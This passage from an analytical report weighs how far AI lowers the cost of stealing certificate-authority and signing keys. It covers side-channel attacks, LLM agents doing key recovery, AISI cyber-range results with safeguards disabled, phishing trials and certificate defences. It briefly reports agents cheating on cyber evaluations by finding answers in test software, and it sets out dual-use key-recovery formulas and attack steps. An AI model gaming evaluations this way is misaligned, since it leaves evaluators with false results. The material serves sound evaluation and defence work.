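| 100 | 13,781 | 98% |

Traces vary, and some make a wrong value look more likely, but the correct value's average advantage accumulates as traces are added. Researchers therefore report how many traces an attack needs. They also report guessing entropy, the average rank of the true key among the candidates when they repeat the attack with different traces. If the true byte ranks first, first, third and seventh in four attempts, the guessing entropy is 3. Random guessing among 256 values would give 128.5. A network's accuracy on single traces is a poor substitute for either measure, and Masure, Dumas and Prouff note that several papers questioned machine-learning attacks for this reason.

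Guessing entropy can be misleading too. *Is it Really Broken?* (Rousselot, Heydemann and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a record-setting attack on recorded signals from a heavily masked and shuffled version of AES. The guessing entropy had fallen as it should in a successful attack, but only because the network had learned that some intermediate numbers were more common than others in the data. That was enough to push the true key up the ranking, even though the network had learned nothing from the chip's signals.

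### ASCAD

Those recordings belong to the second version of ASCAD, a public collection of traces. The first version appeared in 2018 and became the field's main benchmark, according to *Interpreting Emergent Features in Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis* (2025). That version contains traces of masked AES on a simple 8-bit microcontroller. *Machine Learning-Based AES Key Recovery via Side-Channel Analysis on the ASCAD Dataset* (2025) reports that the fixed-key set has 50,000 traces for training and 10,000 for the attack, and credits the data to ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency.

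Early studies usually cut each trace down to the 1% or so where an expert expected a particular key byte to leak. In *A Simple Transformer Pipeline for Full-Key Side-Channel Attacks on Uncropped Datasets*, Gammell and Roy (2026) instead gave whole traces to an ordinary transformer, which predicted all 16 key bytes together and usually needed only one trace from the attack set. On the fixed-key data, it needed an average of 1.01 traces per masked byte, compared with 5.6 for the better of two networks from 2022. Training took at most 3.34 hours on one graphics processor, which would cost less than $4 at an assumed rental price of $1 an hour.

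That price covers one training run with settings the researchers had already chosen. Napoli, Leporati and colleagues (2025) write that random search is arguably still the best way to choose a network's settings, but that it is much less likely to succeed on complex targets. Gammell and Roy caution that they did not give the older methods the same computing budget and tested only AES with the simplest kind of masking. Results on ASCAD can now show whether a network works at all, but they are a poor guide to the cost of attacking a modern security chip.

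### Neural networks against classical statistics

Neural networks don't always beat correlation analysis. Ledger Donjon, the security team of the hardware wallet company Ledger, attacked an implementation of the post-quantum standard ML-KEM that had no masking or shuffling, running on a common microcontroller, the STM32F4. Correlation analysis recovered the secret from about 40 traces, collected in under a minute, while a neural network needed about 400. The two attacks targeted slightly different routines in different versions of the software, so the tenfold difference is only approximate.

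This neural attack did not need a second device. For each of the 3,329 possible values of a secret number, the team assumed the value was correct, labelled the traces accordingly and trained a small network. The network learned best when the assumed value was correct. Ledger Donjon presents the method as useful against protected chips, where the attacker may not know how power relates to the data, but has not yet tested this. The labels in this attack were Hamming weights, so it still relied on the same assumption as correlation analysis.

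Classical methods also do well against a masked version of ML-KEM (then called Kyber). *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) cites an attack that recovered the key from about 2,200 traces using only belief propagation, a standard way of combining many uncertain clues. It also cites an attack that recovers ML-DSA signing keys from four traces, without a training device.

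The evidence for neural networks is stronger on long or badly aligned traces. Correlation analysis compares the same moment across many traces, so it works poorly when that moment shifts. *Robust Single-Trace Full-Key Extraction from Million-Point Traces With Cross-Implementation Transfer* (Gohr, Laus and Leander, 2026) applied a neural network to public recordings of elliptic-curve computations. Protected software may split a secret into several random shares, and the network recovered complete 256-bit shares from single traces, even when the traces were shifted by up to 61% of their length. Training took minutes on one graphics processor, and the trained network worked on other datasets with little loss. Previous neural attacks on such long traces needed much more computing and recovered only parts of each share.

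*A comparison of deep learning approaches for power-based side-channel attacks* (Capoferri, Barenghi and colleagues, 2025) describes neural attacks as similar to or better than template attacks, a classical method from 2002 that also trains on a known device. But Boussam and Calleja Albillos (2025) complain that researchers have sometimes proposed neural methods without analysing what they add to classical statistics, and *SoK* (Karayalcin, Krcek and Picek, 2025) found that published results are difficult to reproduce fully. If a new network needs few traces to recover a key, that is therefore weak evidence that AI helps attackers unless somebody has also tried a good classical attack on the same traces.

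### Language models that run the analysis

Neural networks replace some of an expert's work on the traces. Language models might replace more of it, because they can write the analysis program and decide what to try next. Waligóra (2025), in *Large Language Models in side-channel cryptanalysis*, connected two versions of GPT-4 to a ChipWhisperer, an open-source kit for power analysis. The models attacked AES on an ordinary microcontroller, in three widely used libraries, including wolfSSL. In one run, a model collected 200 traces in about ten seconds and found the first key byte two seconds later.

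Waligóra concludes that a non-expert with a language model could carry out such attacks, but the experiments measured how many examples the models needed, not how novices performed. Waligóra also supplied the measuring equipment and a fast correlation program. The program's output included the rank of the correct key byte, which an attacker would not know.

Gurram, Idowu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM-Orchestrated Side-Channel Extraction Against Fully Unrolled and Masked Architectures*, gave an agent a harder target, an AES circuit on a test board. The circuit does many operations at once, which hides the signal in noise. Standard correlation analysis failed, with a correlation of about 0.11. The agent then subtracted a baseline measurement, which raised the peak correlation above 0.318 for all 16 bytes. Baseline subtraction is a classical technique, and the study compared it with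 the failed first method rather than with an expert who could also change approach.

In *SCA-GPT*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) built an agent for testing laboratories and gave it special tools and reference documents. It assessed 13 sets of real traces from smart cards, microcontrollers and programmable chips against an international standard. With three different language models, it completed 88% to 95% of the assessments correctly, in an average of 253 seconds each. A general-purpose agent without those tools and documents completed none. An assessment counted as correct if its test report was correct, which does not always involve recovering a key.

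The best evidence on expert labour comes from a company that sells an AI platform for this work. *Revisiting a Masked AES Side-Channel Attack in half a day with AI* (Gagnerot, 2026) describes using a language model to improve a published attack on a microcontroller protected by both masking and shuffling. The model produced a working copy of the attack within an hour. By the end of the session, a filter that isolates the useful part of the signal had cut the number of traces needed from 15,000 to about 10,000, although by one of Gagnerot's counts only eight in ten runs succeeded with that many. The project took about half a day of Gagnerot's attention and 24 hours of computing.

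Gagnerot had worked in side-channel analysis before and insists that the expert is still necessary. No second expert did the same job without AI, so the labour saved is unknown. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, goes further and asserts that language-model agents lower the expertise and cost that side-channel attacks require. Its main example, Yaman's thesis *AgentSCA* (2023), compares how often different language-model methods analyse the signals correctly, but doesn't measure what an attack costs.

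### Signing tokens, smart cards and HSMs

Certified security chips are much harder targets than test boards, but they sometimes fail too. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, recovered a private key from a YubiKey 5Ci, a USB token that people use to log in to websites. Its security chip, made by Infineon, produces elliptic-curve signatures. For each signature the chip picks a fresh secret number k and computes two values, r and s. If h is the hash of the signed message, d is the private key and N is a fixed public number, then

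s = (h + rd) / k (mod N), and therefore d = (ks − h) / r (mod N)

Everything except k and the private key d is public, so anyone who learns k for one signature can calculate d. Infineon's software divided by k using a procedure whose timing depended on the number it was processing. Roche measured the timing differences in the chip's radio emissions. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 certification evaluations at the two highest levels.

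The equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. Roche also used an oscilloscope that added about €30,000, but is confident that the cheaper one would have been enough. An attacker needs the token for a few minutes of recording, plus the time to open its case, and also needs the victim's password for accounts that require one. The calculations took about 24 hours, but Roche thinks more engineering could reduce this to less than an hour.

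Finding the flaw took two years. A YubiKey doesn't let its owner choose or read the private key, so Roche first studied a cheap programmable smart card with a similar Infineon chip. If we assume one full-time researcher at €100,000 a year, the first key cost about €210,000, with equipment making up less than 5%. AI that halved the research time would have reduced the total to €110,000. Much of the research involved forming and testing guesses about hidden software. Language models may well speed this up, but nobody has measured the effect on a certified chip.

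Once a method is public, later attackers need far less research. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security company NCC Group tried to repeat Roche's attack in two weeks with a home-made probe. The team captured the leaking signal but ran out of time before recovering a key.

Needing fewer traces matters more to an attacker who has to return a device before its owner notices it is missing. Roche needed about seven hours to record 1,000 signatures from the smart card while studying it. At that rate, needing 5,000 fewer traces, as in Gagnerot's attack, would save 35 hours, compared with four minutes on Waligóra's test board.

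The same flaw affected the YubiHSM 2, a very small HSM that plugs into a USB port. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024) lists the device as vulnerable if its firmware is older than version 2.4.0. Yubico rated the problem moderate because an attacker needs physical possession of the device and specialised equipment. Roche demonstrated the key theft on the YubiKey, not on the YubiHSM 2.

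Physical access is the main obstacle to these attacks on a large CA. A better neural network doesn't help an outsider put a probe next to an HSM in a vault. An insider might be able to, but could often do as much damage more easily by misusing the signing system or by copying keys while they are outside the protected hardware, as they were during eMudhra's transfer between HSMs.

Code-signing tokens are more exposed, since a software publisher may keep one in a desk drawer. A thief who takes the token can sign only until the owner notices and has the certificate revoked, but one who extracts the key and returns the token has a copy the owner doesn't know about.

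Physical access is easiest when the attacker can buy the device. If a manufacturer puts the same secret in every unit, one laboratory attack can expose all of them. KeeLoq, a system for car and garage remote controls, failed in this way in 2008. Researchers extracted a manufacturer's key by power analysis, using classical statistics. They could then copy a remote by intercepting its radio messages from up to 100 metres away.

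## Controlled tests of AI agents and of people using AI

Few attackers can put a probe next to a large CA's hardware. Most would have to break into its network or deceive its staff, and researchers have tested how well AI does both. Unlike most case reports, their results include failed attempts, so they can be used to make a rough estimate of what part of an attack costs.

### The Last Ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests new AI models. Its best-known cyber range, The Last Ones, is a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the goal is to take sensitive data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, including exploring the network, exploiting flaws, stealing login details and moving between machines.

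AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, and the designers built in a route for it to find. Nobody defends the network, and the agent is not penalized for setting off alarms.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it finished in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published a month later, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a range that imitates an industrial site, in three of ten attempts.

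Other models soon gained this ability. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with AISI's American counterpart, tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to let anyone download it. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built a harder network called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. It belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes three separate Windows networks, for office work, administration and research. The defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, security software on the machines and a dedicated workstation for administrators. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that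 the designers did not deliberately include an attack route this time.

Each agent started on a machine with network access but no login for the company's systems. It succeeded if it recovered the password hash of the main administrator account in the research network. The hash is a stored value computed from the password, and an attacker can often use it to log in without knowing the password. AISI told the agents to recover this hash but gave them no further help.

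GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An unrelated technical fault stopped a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different instructions. Besides trying known techniques, the two Astra models formed guesses about how the protected services worked, tested them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

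The last column of the next table gives a 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates that fit the number of successes reasonably well.

| Results published | Model | Range | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
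| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be partly luck, because their intervals overlap a lot. The change by December is too large to attribute to luck. The best models went from sometimes beating a weak network with a planted route to reliably beating a stronger network with no planted route.

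#### Conditions that made the test easier

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make OpenAI's models refuse to help with hacking. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. A criminal with an ordinary account would get less help from the released version.

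Attackers can usually remove the safeguards from a model they can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that the best downloadable models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, attackers could have a downloadable equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. AISI warns that the gap may change, particularly after closed models' large advances in spring 2026.

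The network had automatic security software but no active defenders. Staff at a CA might notice and cut off an intruder who spends 15 hours running experiments on internal systems, but the test did not measure how often that would happen. AISI also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates login secrets from the rest of the computer, because it did not work properly in the simulation. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

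A mistake in the router's settings also let the agents make their connections look as if they came from inside the network, so they could contact protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. Zero Energy is therefore good evidence about moving through a network but poor evidence about getting into one. AISI plans to test the two stages separately in the next version.

The test network also lacked the cloud systems, real users and forgotten old machines that a real network may have. This could have made the test easier than a real attack, because the agents had less to explore, or harder, because they had fewer weak spots to find. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because a larger budget or a skilled human partner might have improved them.

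### How close the agents came to a signing key

Zorz's description of Zero Energy, based on AISI's technical report, mentions no CA, key store or signing service. Zorz doesn't list everything in the network, so it may have included an internal CA, which many companies use to issue certificates to their own staff and machines. But finding one would not have counted towards success, which depended only on the administrator's password hash. In The Last Ones, agents scored points for progress towards the database. AISI's published results for the two ranges therefore contain no success rate for stealing a private key or obtaining a false certificate.

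The administrator account is still relevant because an agent that took over such an account would have done most of what DigiNotar's intruder did inside the network. The agent would then need to learn how the issuing software works and get the HSMs to sign something, and neither range tests those steps.

A CA today should be harder to attack than DigiNotar was. An agent that controls the computers could perhaps get around the second login step on accounts that issue certificates, for example by taking over a session after an employee has logged in. Using a root key that stays in an offline vault and signs only at a person's command would be much harder. A range that included both protections could measure how much they add to the attacker's cost.

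### What the agents' runs cost

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. News reports often quote the best run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, but an attacker can't count on matching it.

All 12 runs succeeded, so allowing for failed attempts hardly changes the $168. If the success rate were 74%, the bottom of the confidence interval, each success would cost about $230. Both figures are approximate because they use the median cost, which is what AISI gives, but the cost per success depends on the average, which a few very expensive runs could raise without affecting the median.

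AISI hasn't published how long a human expert would need for Zero Energy. Building a network and breaking into it are different jobs, as Thesis9 points out, so the five months AISI spent building the range can't fairly be compared with the five-hour run, as some coverage did. At an assumed $100 an hour, the agent's $168 would pay an expert for an hour and 41 minutes. An expert probably couldn't break into an unfamiliar, hardened network in that time, so the agent was very likely cheaper for this stage. The size of the saving is unknown, since ten hours of expert work would cost about six times as much as the agent, and 200 hours about 120 times as much.

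AISI estimates that a human expert would need twenty hours to complete The Last Ones, which would cost $2,000 at the same rate. If the expert always succeeded and an agent succeeded in 60% of its runs, the agent would be cheaper as long as a run cost less than $1,200. In July, AISI's price for a full-length run was far lower, at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the downloadable model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But these are prices per attempt, and in AISI's tests Opus 4.6 did not finish the range, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. An attacker might buy a hundred $1.19 runs without any of them succeeding.

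These prices exclude what AISI provided for free. An attacker also needs an account with the safeguards off (or a suitable downloadable model), a way into the network, and someone to choose the target and use the result. These could easily cost more than the $168 in an attack on a CA.

### Tests of cryptographic skill

Capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) are smaller tests. In each, the contestant must exploit a security weakness to find a short piece of hidden text, the flag, which proves success. AISI has about 95 CTFs at four levels of difficulty. The Decoder lists cryptographic attacks among the advanced ones, along with reverse-engineering programs and exploiting memory errors.

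A typical beginner's challenge in cryptography contains a planted mistake. In the signature formula from the YubiKey attack, for instance, k is a secret number that should be new each time. If a careless program uses the same k for two messages with hashes h₁ and h₂, the signatures contain

s₁ = (h₁ + rd) / k and s₂ = (h₂ + rd) / k (mod N)

The value r depends only on k, so it is the same in both. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the private key:

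s₁ − s₂ = (h₁ − h₂) / k, and therefore k = (h₁ − h₂) / (s₁ − s₂) (mod N)

Everything on the right is public. Once the contestant knows k, either signature gives the private key d. In 2010 hackers exploited this mistake to compute the key Sony used to sign PlayStation 3 software.

A model that solves this challenge has recognised a textbook error, but a short program that compares the r values of published signatures can do the same at almost no cost. A high score on such tasks therefore shows that the model can recognise known errors, but not that it helps attackers do more than they could with existing tools. The challenge also always contains a mistake, while most real keys don't have one.

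AISI does not publish a separate score for cryptography, so even a perfect overall score would not show whether a model was unusually good at cryptography or only at the other skills. In April, Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% at that level and 99% at the level below, and puts it slightly ahead of Mythos Preview. AISI's earlier figure for Mythos Preview was higher than 71.4%, so such small differences mean little.

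Other benchmarks are harder but even less specific to keys.

| Benchmark | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Hard level | Find and exploit unknown flaws in real products | GPT-6 Astra 39%, GPT-5.6 Sol 17% |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out a whole attack and recover from mistakes | GPT-6 Astra 59%, GPT-5.6 Sol 27% |
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in part of Chrome | Best models gained full control in 20 on average, Kimi K3 in none |

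The first two results come from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models. Neither model solved any challenge at Elite, FrontierCyber's top level. ExploitBench comes from Carnegie Mellon University, and the scores are from UK AISI / CAISI.

For cryptanalysis, the published research is better evidence than any of these scores. Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK that nobody knew existed, and Anthropic reported what the search cost. That research doesn't give a success rate, but a benchmark could. Testers could give a model 50 cryptographic methods, some sound and some with a weakness known only to the testers, and record the cost of every search, including those that find nothing.

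### People with and without AI

Tests of agents alone leave out the people who use them. RAND, an American research organisation, ran one of the few trials in which people attempted hacking tasks both with and without AI. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result. The participants included novices and people with technical training, some with a background in security. They had up to eight hours for the harder challenges, and those with AI used the best chatbots available in August 2025.

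AI made no statistically significant difference. Most participants struggled even with its help, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges.

A result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that AI had no effect. Suppose a trial has 30 people in each group, and 20% succeed without AI and 40% with it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +43 percentage points. Because this includes zero, a researcher would report the result as not significant, even though the data are also consistent with a very large effect. RAND's finding is therefore weak evidence against a benefit from the chatbots of 2025, and even weaker evidence about current models.

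RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running models available in April 2026. The agent solved each challenge in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge and intervened only when a program got stuck.

RAND's retest used newer models, replaced chatbots with an agent that runs programs itself, and took the participants out almost entirely. Because these changes were made at once, the retest can't show which mattered most. That may not matter for a novice's costs, since anyone who can install Claude Code can now get the agent's result. Eight hours of a person's time would cost $800 at $100 an hour, and people in the first trial usually failed in that time.

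The retest is much less informative about experts. An experienced attacker with ordinary tools might have solved the same challenges quickly, but RAND doesn't report that comparison. AISI has timed experts on more than a third of its small tasks and uses estimates for the rest. It also reports that, on tasks both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. But it doesn't give the experts' times for those tasks, so its figures can't be used to calculate a saving over experts.

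None of these trials measured whether AI helps people steal a private key or obtain a false certificate, and no published human trial appears to have done so. RAND's result, which concerns general hacking skill, suggests that novices can now perform some technical stages of an attack that they previously couldn't. But to steal a CA's key, they would also need to choose an attack route, avoid detection and understand how CAs work.

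### Phishing trials

An attacker can also get into a CA through its support or validation staff, as the intruders at DigiCert did with a malicious file. Several trials have compared phishing emails written by AI with those written by people. The main measure is the click rate, the share of recipients who click the link.

In 2023 Fredrik Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 112 volunteers. They reported click rates of 19–28% for generic emails, 30–44% for emails written by GPT-4, and 69–79% for emails that people wrote using a set of persuasion rules. In 2024 Heiding and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models and 101 volunteers. This time a system looked up each person online and wrote them a personal email without human help.

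| Email, 2024 trial | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written and researched by AI | 54% |
| AI with a person checking | 56% |

The jump in click rate from 12% to 54%, often quoted as the effect of AI, also includes the effect of personalisation, because it compares personalised AI emails with generic ones. The fair comparison is with the human experts' emails, and AI made no difference to the click rate there. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate for the AI emails could be anywhere from about 35% to 72%, and AI might have been noticeably better or worse than the experts. The models are also two years old.

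If the success rates are equal, AI can only help attackers by lowering their costs. In 2023, IBM's security team compared phishing emails written by its experts and by ChatGPT in a test on about 1,600 employees of a healthcare company. The experts usually needed about 16 hours to write an email, while ChatGPT produced one after five instructions and five minutes of work. The human email got clicks from 14% of recipients and the AI email from 11%.

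At an assumed $60 an hour, the 16 hours spent on the human email would cost $960, and the five minutes spent on the AI email would cost $5. If each email went to 800 people, that would be $1.20 and 0.6 cents per message. The AI email would be about 200 times cheaper, but the attacker would save only $955. That saving hardly matters in an attack on one CA, where the rest of the attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars. It matters more to criminals who write separate emails to thousands of people.

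#### Why these rates do not apply to CA staff

The 2024 trial's results from volunteers are weak evidence about how CA employees would behave. CA staff who verify applicants have had phishing training, and they handle unusual requests from strangers all day, which could make them more or less careful. A trial with links in personal emails also doesn't measure mistakes like the one at DigiCert, where a support agent kept retrying a blocked file.

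After a click, the attacker still needs the employee to run a program or enter a password, a way past the second login step, and an account with useful permissions. If 10% of staff clicked, 30% of those gave up a password and 10% of those passwords led to a usable account, each email would have a 0.3% chance of giving the attacker a usable account. Nobody has published the last two rates for a CA.

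On the other hand, an attacker usually needs only one employee. If each person has an independent chance p of clicking, the chance that at least one of n people clicks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a click rate of 5%, an attacker who emails 50 employees has a 92% chance of getting at least one click. But each email also gives someone a chance to report the attack. In IBM's test, 59% of recipients reported the AI email as suspicious, compared with 52% for the human one. If half of recipients report the email, an attacker who writes to only five employees has a 97% chance of being reported at least once and, at a 5% click rate, a 23% chance of getting a click. For an attack on a CA, how quickly staff report a message and the security team reacts may therefore matter more than the average click rate.

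### What a valid measurement would need

To measure uplift, researchers would need a test range that resembles a CA. It should have a support desk, a domain validation system, issuing servers, an HSM with a test key, and its own trust chain and CT log that no real browser trusts. An attacker would succeed by obtaining a false certificate or a copy of the key, or by making the HSM sign something false. Researchers should score these outcomes separately because they expose different people. They should also record whether the attacker used the certificate or key before the defenders revoked the certificate.

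Both groups of attackers must have the same target and the same starting access. The researchers would sort participants by skill, for example into novices, working security testers and experts, then randomly assign the people at each level to work with or without AI. The group without AI should have good conventional tools, including vulnerability scanners, secret scanners and public exploit collections. A third group of agents working alone would show whether people improve the results.

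A test needs active defenders, who should not know which group is attacking. They should have the tools a real CA would have, including AI if real CAs use it. An agent that sends 1,500 commands an hour may finish sooner than a person but also trigger more alarms, and a test on an undefended network measures only the difference in speed.

Researchers must restore the range after every run. RAND saw one model use changes that a different model had left on a target, which cut the time and cost of its run. Researchers must also read the records of what each agent did, because an agent can find the answer in the test software without breaking into anything. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

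Failed runs have to stay in the calculation. Suppose 80 people in each group attack the range and their time costs $100 an hour:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per person | 40 hours | 25 hours |
| Average cost of the AI | $0 | $200 |
| Total spent by the group | $320,000 | $216,000 |
| Successes | 16 | 32 |
| Cost per success | $20,000 | $6,750 |

AI cuts the cost per success by 66%. The average cost of an attempt falls by 33%, from $4,000 to $2,700, but that comparison doesn't account for how often attempts fail. Researchers also need to decide beforehand how to count interrupted runs. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on Zero Energy is 100% if the run with the technical fault is excluded, and 92% if it counts as a failure.

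Such a trial would be expensive but feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 20% to 40%, it would need about 82 people in each group. If a well-defended CA kept the success rates down to 2% and 4%, the trial would need more than 1,100 in each group. Researchers could reduce that number by also measuring the time and cost of each stage, such as getting a foothold, reaching the issuing servers and producing a false certificate, and by starting some runs partway through the attack. They would still need enough complete attacks to check whether a saving at one stage carries over to the whole attack.

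## Operational records of detection, repair and replacement

Cheaper attacks matter less if defenders can make a stolen key or false certificate useless before the attacker gains much from it. Defenders have become faster at this for website certificates, mostly through new rules and ordinary software rather than AI. They have done worse at fixing software flaws, because AI has helped people find flaws much faster than developers repair them.

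### What limits the value of a stolen key

| Safeguard | Effect on a stolen website key | Effect on a false certificate | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT monitoring | None, because the thief uses the real certificate | Exposes it, usually within about a day | Domain owner or monitoring service |
| Revocation and block lists | Stop its use once somebody reports it | Stop its use once somebody reports it | CA or browser maker |
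| Short lifetime | Ends its use at expiry, if the owner changes keys | Ends its use at expiry | Nobody |

CAs and browser makers introduced Certificate Transparency (CT) logs after break-ins such as the one at DigiNotar. According to GitGuardian, the logs received more than 5 billion different certificates in 2025, but a domain owner only has to search them for a few names, which ordinary software does well. The logs also help after an attack. For example, Google searched them for other victims of the registry hijacks.

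Browser block lists work fastest when they identify a key instead of a single certificate. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that Chrome's block covered every certificate that shared the weak keys, including any that another CA signed. Chrome fetched the new list without an update or a restart, which helped Google block the keys within 100 minutes.

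Website owners often replace a certificate after a leak without revoking the old one, which leaves the thief with a working key and certificate. In their study of leaked keys, GitGuardian and Google checked about 1,700 valid certificates offline, and for nearly 22% of them the website was already using a different certificate.

### Towards 47-day certificates

Expiry limits the use of a stolen key even if nobody notices the theft. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) shortens the maximum lifetime of public website certificates in stages. Of the 30 CAs that voted, 25 were in favour and five abstained, and all four browser makers voted in favour. The ballot argues that revocation depends on several parties acting in time, which they often don't, while software enforces expiry dates very reliably, and it does not cite AI as a reason for the change.

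The dates in the next table come from DigiCert. The third column is for a key stolen at a random moment in the certificate's life, when on average half the lifetime remains. The last column shows how many keys a thief would have to steal to impersonate the site for a whole year, if each certificate has a new key and the thief steals it on the first day.

| Certificate issued | Maximum lifetime | Average time left after a theft | Thefts needed for a year |
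|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days | 1 |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days | 2 |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days | 4 |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days | 8 |

If short key lifetimes force a thief to steal eight keys a year instead of one, and each theft costs $20,000, a year of access rises from $20,000 to $160,000. If AI cut the cost of each theft to $2,500, the total would fall back to $20,000. Short lifetimes hardly affect an intruder who needs only an afternoon of access, or one who still controls the server and can read each new key at almost no cost. They are most effective against a thief who gets one copy of a key and cannot come back for the next.

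Replacing keys often would also help against a mathematical attack that needs months of computing per key. If an attacker needed six months to compute a website's key and the owner replaced it every 47 days, each key would be out of use long before the attacker had it.

#### Why reusing a key cancels the benefit

The ballot limits how long a certificate lasts, but an owner can reuse the key in the next one. Suppose a thief copies a key on day 10 of a 47-day certificate. If the owner changes keys at renewal, the stolen key works for another 37 days. If the owner keeps the key, the thief can download the new certificate, which the server sends to every visitor, and impersonate the site for 47 days more. An owner who kept the same key for three years would renew about 23 times without shutting the thief out.

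The study of leaked keys found that some owners keep keys for that long. GitGuardian wants CAs to forbid key reuse, and notes that Let's Encrypt and Certbot, a popular program for obtaining certificates, already change the key at every renewal.

#### Old proof of control

The ballot also shortens the time a CA may reuse a domain validation to issue later certificates, a change that matters more for hijacked domains. The limit was 398 days and will fall to 10. Under the old rule, somebody who controlled a domain for one hour could have ordered a certificate 398 days later and used it for another 398, a total of 796 days. Under the final rule, the total is 57 days. The owner can shorten either period by finding the certificate in the logs and having it revoked.

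These limits apply only to public website certificates, not to code-signing certificates, CA certificates or the certificates that companies issue for internal use. Renewing every few weeks also requires automation. The renewal software needs credentials that an intruder could steal and use to order certificates, although those certificates would appear in CT logs.

### AI that checks the certificate authorities

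Outsiders catch most serious failures at certificate authorities (CAs), according to *When Compliance Records Become the Only Honest Signal*, an essay by a developer of AI tools for checking compliance. It cites a fault in one CA's validation process that went unnoticed for seven and a half years. Audits happen once a year and cover a sample that the CA helps choose, while the software changes daily.

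The developer's system, ForgeIQX, uses AI agents to read many years of CAs' published policies and incident reports. It looks for promises that disappear from later versions and failures that return after a CA reported fixing them. The essay acknowledges that the system can raise too many alarms, and that a CA could satisfy it by improving its reports without improving its operations. The essay gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate.

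Such a system might have flagged eMudhra's vague explanation of its invalid signatures in 2025, but finding the weak keys required testing the certificates.

There is a little more data on using AI to find the owners of leaked keys. Only 16% of the valid certificates in the GitGuardian study named an organisation. The researchers identified the owners of about half by combining several methods, including web searches by language models. GitGuardian doesn't report the models' contribution separately.

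### Merkle Tree Certificates

Post-quantum signatures are large. A P-256 signature takes 64 bytes and the smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420, and a browser checks several signatures for each new connection. Merkle Tree Certificates avoid most of these signatures by letting a CA sign many certificates at once. The CA hashes the certificates, then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains, which it signs. With four certificates whose hashes are A, B, C and D, the CA combines A with B and C with D, then combines the two results. To prove that the first certificate belongs to the set, the website sends B and the combined hash of C and D. The browser computes A from the certificate, repeats the remaining steps and compares the result with the final value, which it received earlier in an update. For a million certificates, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A browser that lacks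 a recent update needs a longer version with signatures.

The certificates come from a public log, so a CA could not issue a working one without logging it. CT now adds logging as a separate step. Building it in doesn't stop a thief who has a website's own key. Google plans to support the new certificates in Chrome and is working with CAs to make them available very early in 2027.

### How quickly developers fix flaws

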